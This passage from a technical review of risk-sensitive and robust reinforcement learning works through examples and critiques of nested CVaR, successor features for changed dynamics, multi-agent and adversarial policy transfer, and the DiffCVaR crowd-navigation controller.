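These formulas reweight whole runs, but a change in the environment usually alters individual transitions, and the effects multiply over a run. Suppose a robot falls only after five slips, and each slip has a 10% probability. If a wetter floor doubles that to 20%, a run with five slips becomes up to 32 times as likely, which exceeds the factor of 20 that CVaR at 5% allows for. If four slips were enough for a fall, the factor would be at most 16, which is within the limit.

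Nested CVaR applies the limit at each step. At a level of 50%, it is the lowest mean return possible when the new dynamics may double the probability of any transition, so it covers the wet floor however many slips it takes to cause a fall. The drawback is extra caution, because the calculation assumes the most harmful doubling in every state at once.

Robust reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest worst-case mean return over a set of possible dynamics. In the version that Nikulski and colleagues describe, each transition probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount. Unlike a multiplier, this allowance can make an outcome possible even if its estimated probability is zero. But it does not necessarily make the agent avoid tail risk. If the chance of disaster can rise by one percentage point on either route, the worst-case mean is 8.9 for the safe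 route and 9.61 for the hazardous one, so the agent still takes the hazardous route.

### Successor features for changed dynamics

Some earlier work combined policies from environments with different dynamics, then continued training in the target environment. In *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023) used a neural network to weight the actions that the source policies proposed in each state. Another policy, trained from scratch, corrected the result or replaced it where the source policies didn't help. Blending actions adds a risk that choosing one of them does not, because if one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the blend may go straight ahead. Their system therefore estimated the danger of each blended action and switched to a backup policy when the estimate was too high. They report fewer safety violations and faster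 learning than several alternatives, but the agent has to practise in the new environment.

Nikulski and colleagues aim to avoid that practice. They assume that transition probabilities, like rewards, are a weighted sum of known features:

P(s′ | s, a) = f(s, a, s′)ᵀp

The dynamics weights p are non-negative and add up to 1. An environment of this kind is called a linear Markov decision process. For each source policy, state and action, the agent stores a matrix τ with a row for each dynamics feature and a column for each reward feature. The policy's estimated value on a new task is pᵀτw, so the agent can change p as easily as the reward weights w.

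The two-route example shows how this works. Suppose the hazardous route has no disasters on a dry floor and a 10% chance of one on an icy floor. The matrix for that route is

| | Ordinary payoff | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 13 | 0 |
| Icy | 11.7 | 0.1 |

With w = (1, −100), the value is 13 for the dry row and 1.7 for the icy row. Weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 gives 10.74, as before. If the weight on icy rises to 0.3, the value falls to 9.61 and the agent takes the safe route without further training.

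The estimate is exact only for the first transition, because τ is based on the source environment's dynamics for every later one. If the icy stretch lies one step beyond the junction, the agent still values the route at 10.74, ignoring discounting. It will compute the correct value when it reaches the ice, but this helps only if it can still turn back.

This error appears in their bound on the distance from the best policy for the target task:

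Q* − Q^π ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × [ F × minⱼ (‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ)) + γF‖w‖ × maxⱼ κⱼ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ]

F is the maximum length of a reward-feature vector, wⱼ is the vector of reward weights for source task j, and ρ is the largest error in the learned τ. The mismatch κⱼ is an upper limit on the total difference between the next-state probabilities of source j and the target. If every κⱼ is zero, the result reduces to a bound for tasks that differ only in their rewards.

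The minimum term is small if at least one source task resembles the target, but the maximum term is small only if every source environment resembles the target, because any source policy might determine the next action. Adding a policy from a very different environment can therefore weaken this guarantee. Adding policies never weakens it when the environments share the same dynamics and the values are exact.

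The bound is also very loose. Suppose all tasks have the same reward weights, F and ‖w‖ are 1, γ is 0.95, τ is exact and every source has the same mismatch κ. The bound is then 16,000κ, but returns can differ by at most 40, so it is informative only when κ is below 0.0025. That corresponds to moving an eighth of a percentage point of probability from one next state to another.

The experiments used a 3 × 4 grid with a reward of +1 at one exit, −1 at another and a small penalty per step. The agent moved as intended with probability 0.65 to 0.95 and otherwise slipped sideways. Nikulski and colleagues trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, then tested on 620 combinations, including those four. They compared their method with universal successor features, which generalise across rewards but do not represent the dynamics, and with two restricted versions of their own method.

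| Method | Mean error in values | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained on varied rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained on varied dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The full method did best on both measures. The version trained only on varied dynamics had the worst value estimates but ranked second for its choice of actions, because an error that affects all actions equally does not change which action ranks highest. The percentages weight every state equally, so a wrong move beside the −1 exit counts the same as one elsewhere.

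The method scores policies by expected return, and in these tests the agent received the true values of p and w. Despite its name, it therefore does not protect against rare outcomes or a worst-case average. Nikulski and colleagues describe the longer routes that the best policy takes on slippery grids as risk-averse, but those routes just have a higher mean return.

In a further test, the agent had to estimate p and w itself, and it earned a far better average return over the first 50 steps than an agent learning from scratch. Fifty steps give the agent little chance to observe a rare disaster directly. The linear assumption could help because p is the same everywhere, so the agent can learn how slippery the dangerous part of the grid is from harmless slips elsewhere, but only if the disaster has the same cause as those slips.

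### Other agents as part of the environment

An agent's environment also changes when the other agents change their behaviour. This is why GPI can fail when each member of a team applies it separately, as Zhao and Li prove with a deterministic counterexample. Two agents each make two choices, and the best joint policy in the library earns 287. Agent 1 picks an action worth 134 to it if its teammate keeps to the old policy, and agent 2 picks one worth 175. But agent 2's choice takes the team to a different second state, so agent 1 ends up with only 93. The team earns 268, less than the best policy in the library.

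This error comes from the prediction of what the teammate will do, and a risk measure would not have prevented it. Every stored return is certain, so its CVaR and entropic utility equal its mean, and both agents would choose the same actions.

Zhao and Li use "safe" to mean that the team's expected return from every state is at least that of the best policy in the library. They call it "unconditionally safe" for the whole team to switch together between stored joint policies. But their definition doesn't cover hazards, so a team that switched this way could still take the hazardous route whenever its mean return was higher.

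Zhao and Li tested the rules with two agents collecting resources on a 5 × 5 grid, and varied the probability that the agents collided when both headed for the same cell. The learned rule in the table is their own method, MA-USFA. It predicts each agent's successor features from its teammates' current goals, and a second network then selects which stored policy each agent follows.

| Collision probability | Each agent chooses separately | Team switches together | Learned rule |
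|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 31.36 | 31.52 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 31.15 | 30.71 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 |

Separate choices work best when the agents cannot interfere with each other, but they do very badly when the agents can. This is partly because predictions about teammates are stale and partly because the features do not include the 2-point penalty for each collision. The stored values would leave out that penalty even if the predictions were perfect. The learned rule scores close to the better of the two fixed rules throughout, but at probabilities of 0.5 and above it scores slightly less than the team that switches together, so it does not quite meet Zhao and Li's own definition of safety.

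An agent facing an opponent needs a different rule, because the opponent responds to the agent's choice. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who take turns and have exactly opposite interests. Only the rewards change between tasks. The paper's version of GPI scores each action by its lowest value across all of the opponent's replies and all stored policies, then chooses the action with the highest score.

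This assumes the worst about the opponent's choices but averages over chance outcomes. The hazardous route would score −100 if an opponent could decide whether the disaster happened, but 10.74 if it happened by chance with the usual 2% probability.

Taking the minimum over stored policies also weakens the guarantee. Amatya and colleagues write that the new policy is no worse than any stored one, but their theorem guarantees only that it does at least as well as the worst of them, minus an allowance for errors. Suppose going left is worth 10 under one stored policy and 0 under another, while going right is worth 3 under both. Ordinary GPI goes left, but their rule goes right, even though going left and then following the first policy is worth 10.

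The rule was tested on a 5 × 5 grid where an evader tries to reach an exit before a pursuer catches it. Before any training on a new exit, the gap between the transferred values and those of a fully trained agent was 0.07, compared with 0.54 for an agent starting afresh. For the exit furthest from the original, the gaps were 0.62 and 0.87. After 2,000 episodes there, the gap with transfer was still 0.45, while a method that reuses old policies during exploration had reached 0.18. Transfer helped at the start, but the old values seem to have slowed later learning when the tasks differed greatly.

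### A trained controller in denser crowds

An agent can also learn during training how to adjust its caution to each situation. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated robot to cross a crowd of moving obstacles. The method does not use GPI or a library of policies. At each step, a neural network proposes a movement and sets a CVaR level and an extra safety margin for each nearby obstacle. An optimiser then makes the smallest change to that movement needed to satisfy the CVaR constraints for the three nearest obstacles.

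The CVaR here applies to the gap between robot and obstacle over the next moment, not to the return. The robot may close the gap, but more slowly as it gets nearer. The obstacle may continue forward or swerve to either side, and each possibility has a normal distribution. For each possibility, the constraint requires a safety score's mean to exceed a multiple of the score's standard deviation. The multiple is 2.06 at a CVaR level of 5% and 0.80 at 50%. Because the optimiser is part of the network during training, the robot learns which levels lead to good results.

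Wang and colleagues trained the robot with 20 obstacles of radius 0.4 metres. They then tested it with 30 obstacles and, separately, with obstacles of radius 0.5 metres. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision. In their results, "SF" stands for a safety filter added after training, not for successor features.

| Method | As in training | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
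|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR controller with a fixed level | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| The same with a safety filter | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |

DiffCVaR's performance dropped the least in the harder conditions. With 30 obstacles it collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 51.8% for the policy with a safety filter, but its successful runs took about 16 seconds instead of 6. Its time in the training conditions is unclear, because one table lists 6.86 seconds and another 14.42.

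More than half of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning seems to come from better observation of the crowd rather than from the CVaR constraints. With the same observation network but no constraints, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of runs under training conditions. With the constraints, learning the CVaR level raised the success rate from 92.0% to 97.0% when the robot could also adjust its safety margin, but only from 84.8% to 85.4% when the margin was fixed.

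Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of a run without collisions, but it is almost meaningless at the settings they used. They let the CVaR levels for the nearby obstacles add up to 0.5 at each step. If that total is split equally among the three nearest obstacles, the guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision is about 80% for one step and less than one in a million for 70 steps in a row. Under their simpler bound, a 95% guarantee over 70 steps would require a total of roughly 0.0007 per step. The robot is also allowed to relax the constraints when no movement satisfies them all. The evidence for its safety therefore comes from the simulated runs.

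Those runs used more and larger obstacles, but the simulator always gave the robot the true distribution of each obstacle's movements, so they did not test the effect of wrong probabilities. If obstacles swerved more often than the robot's model predicted, its CVaR constraints would be calculated from the wrong distribution. A stored tail estimate has the same problem when the chance of disaster changes.
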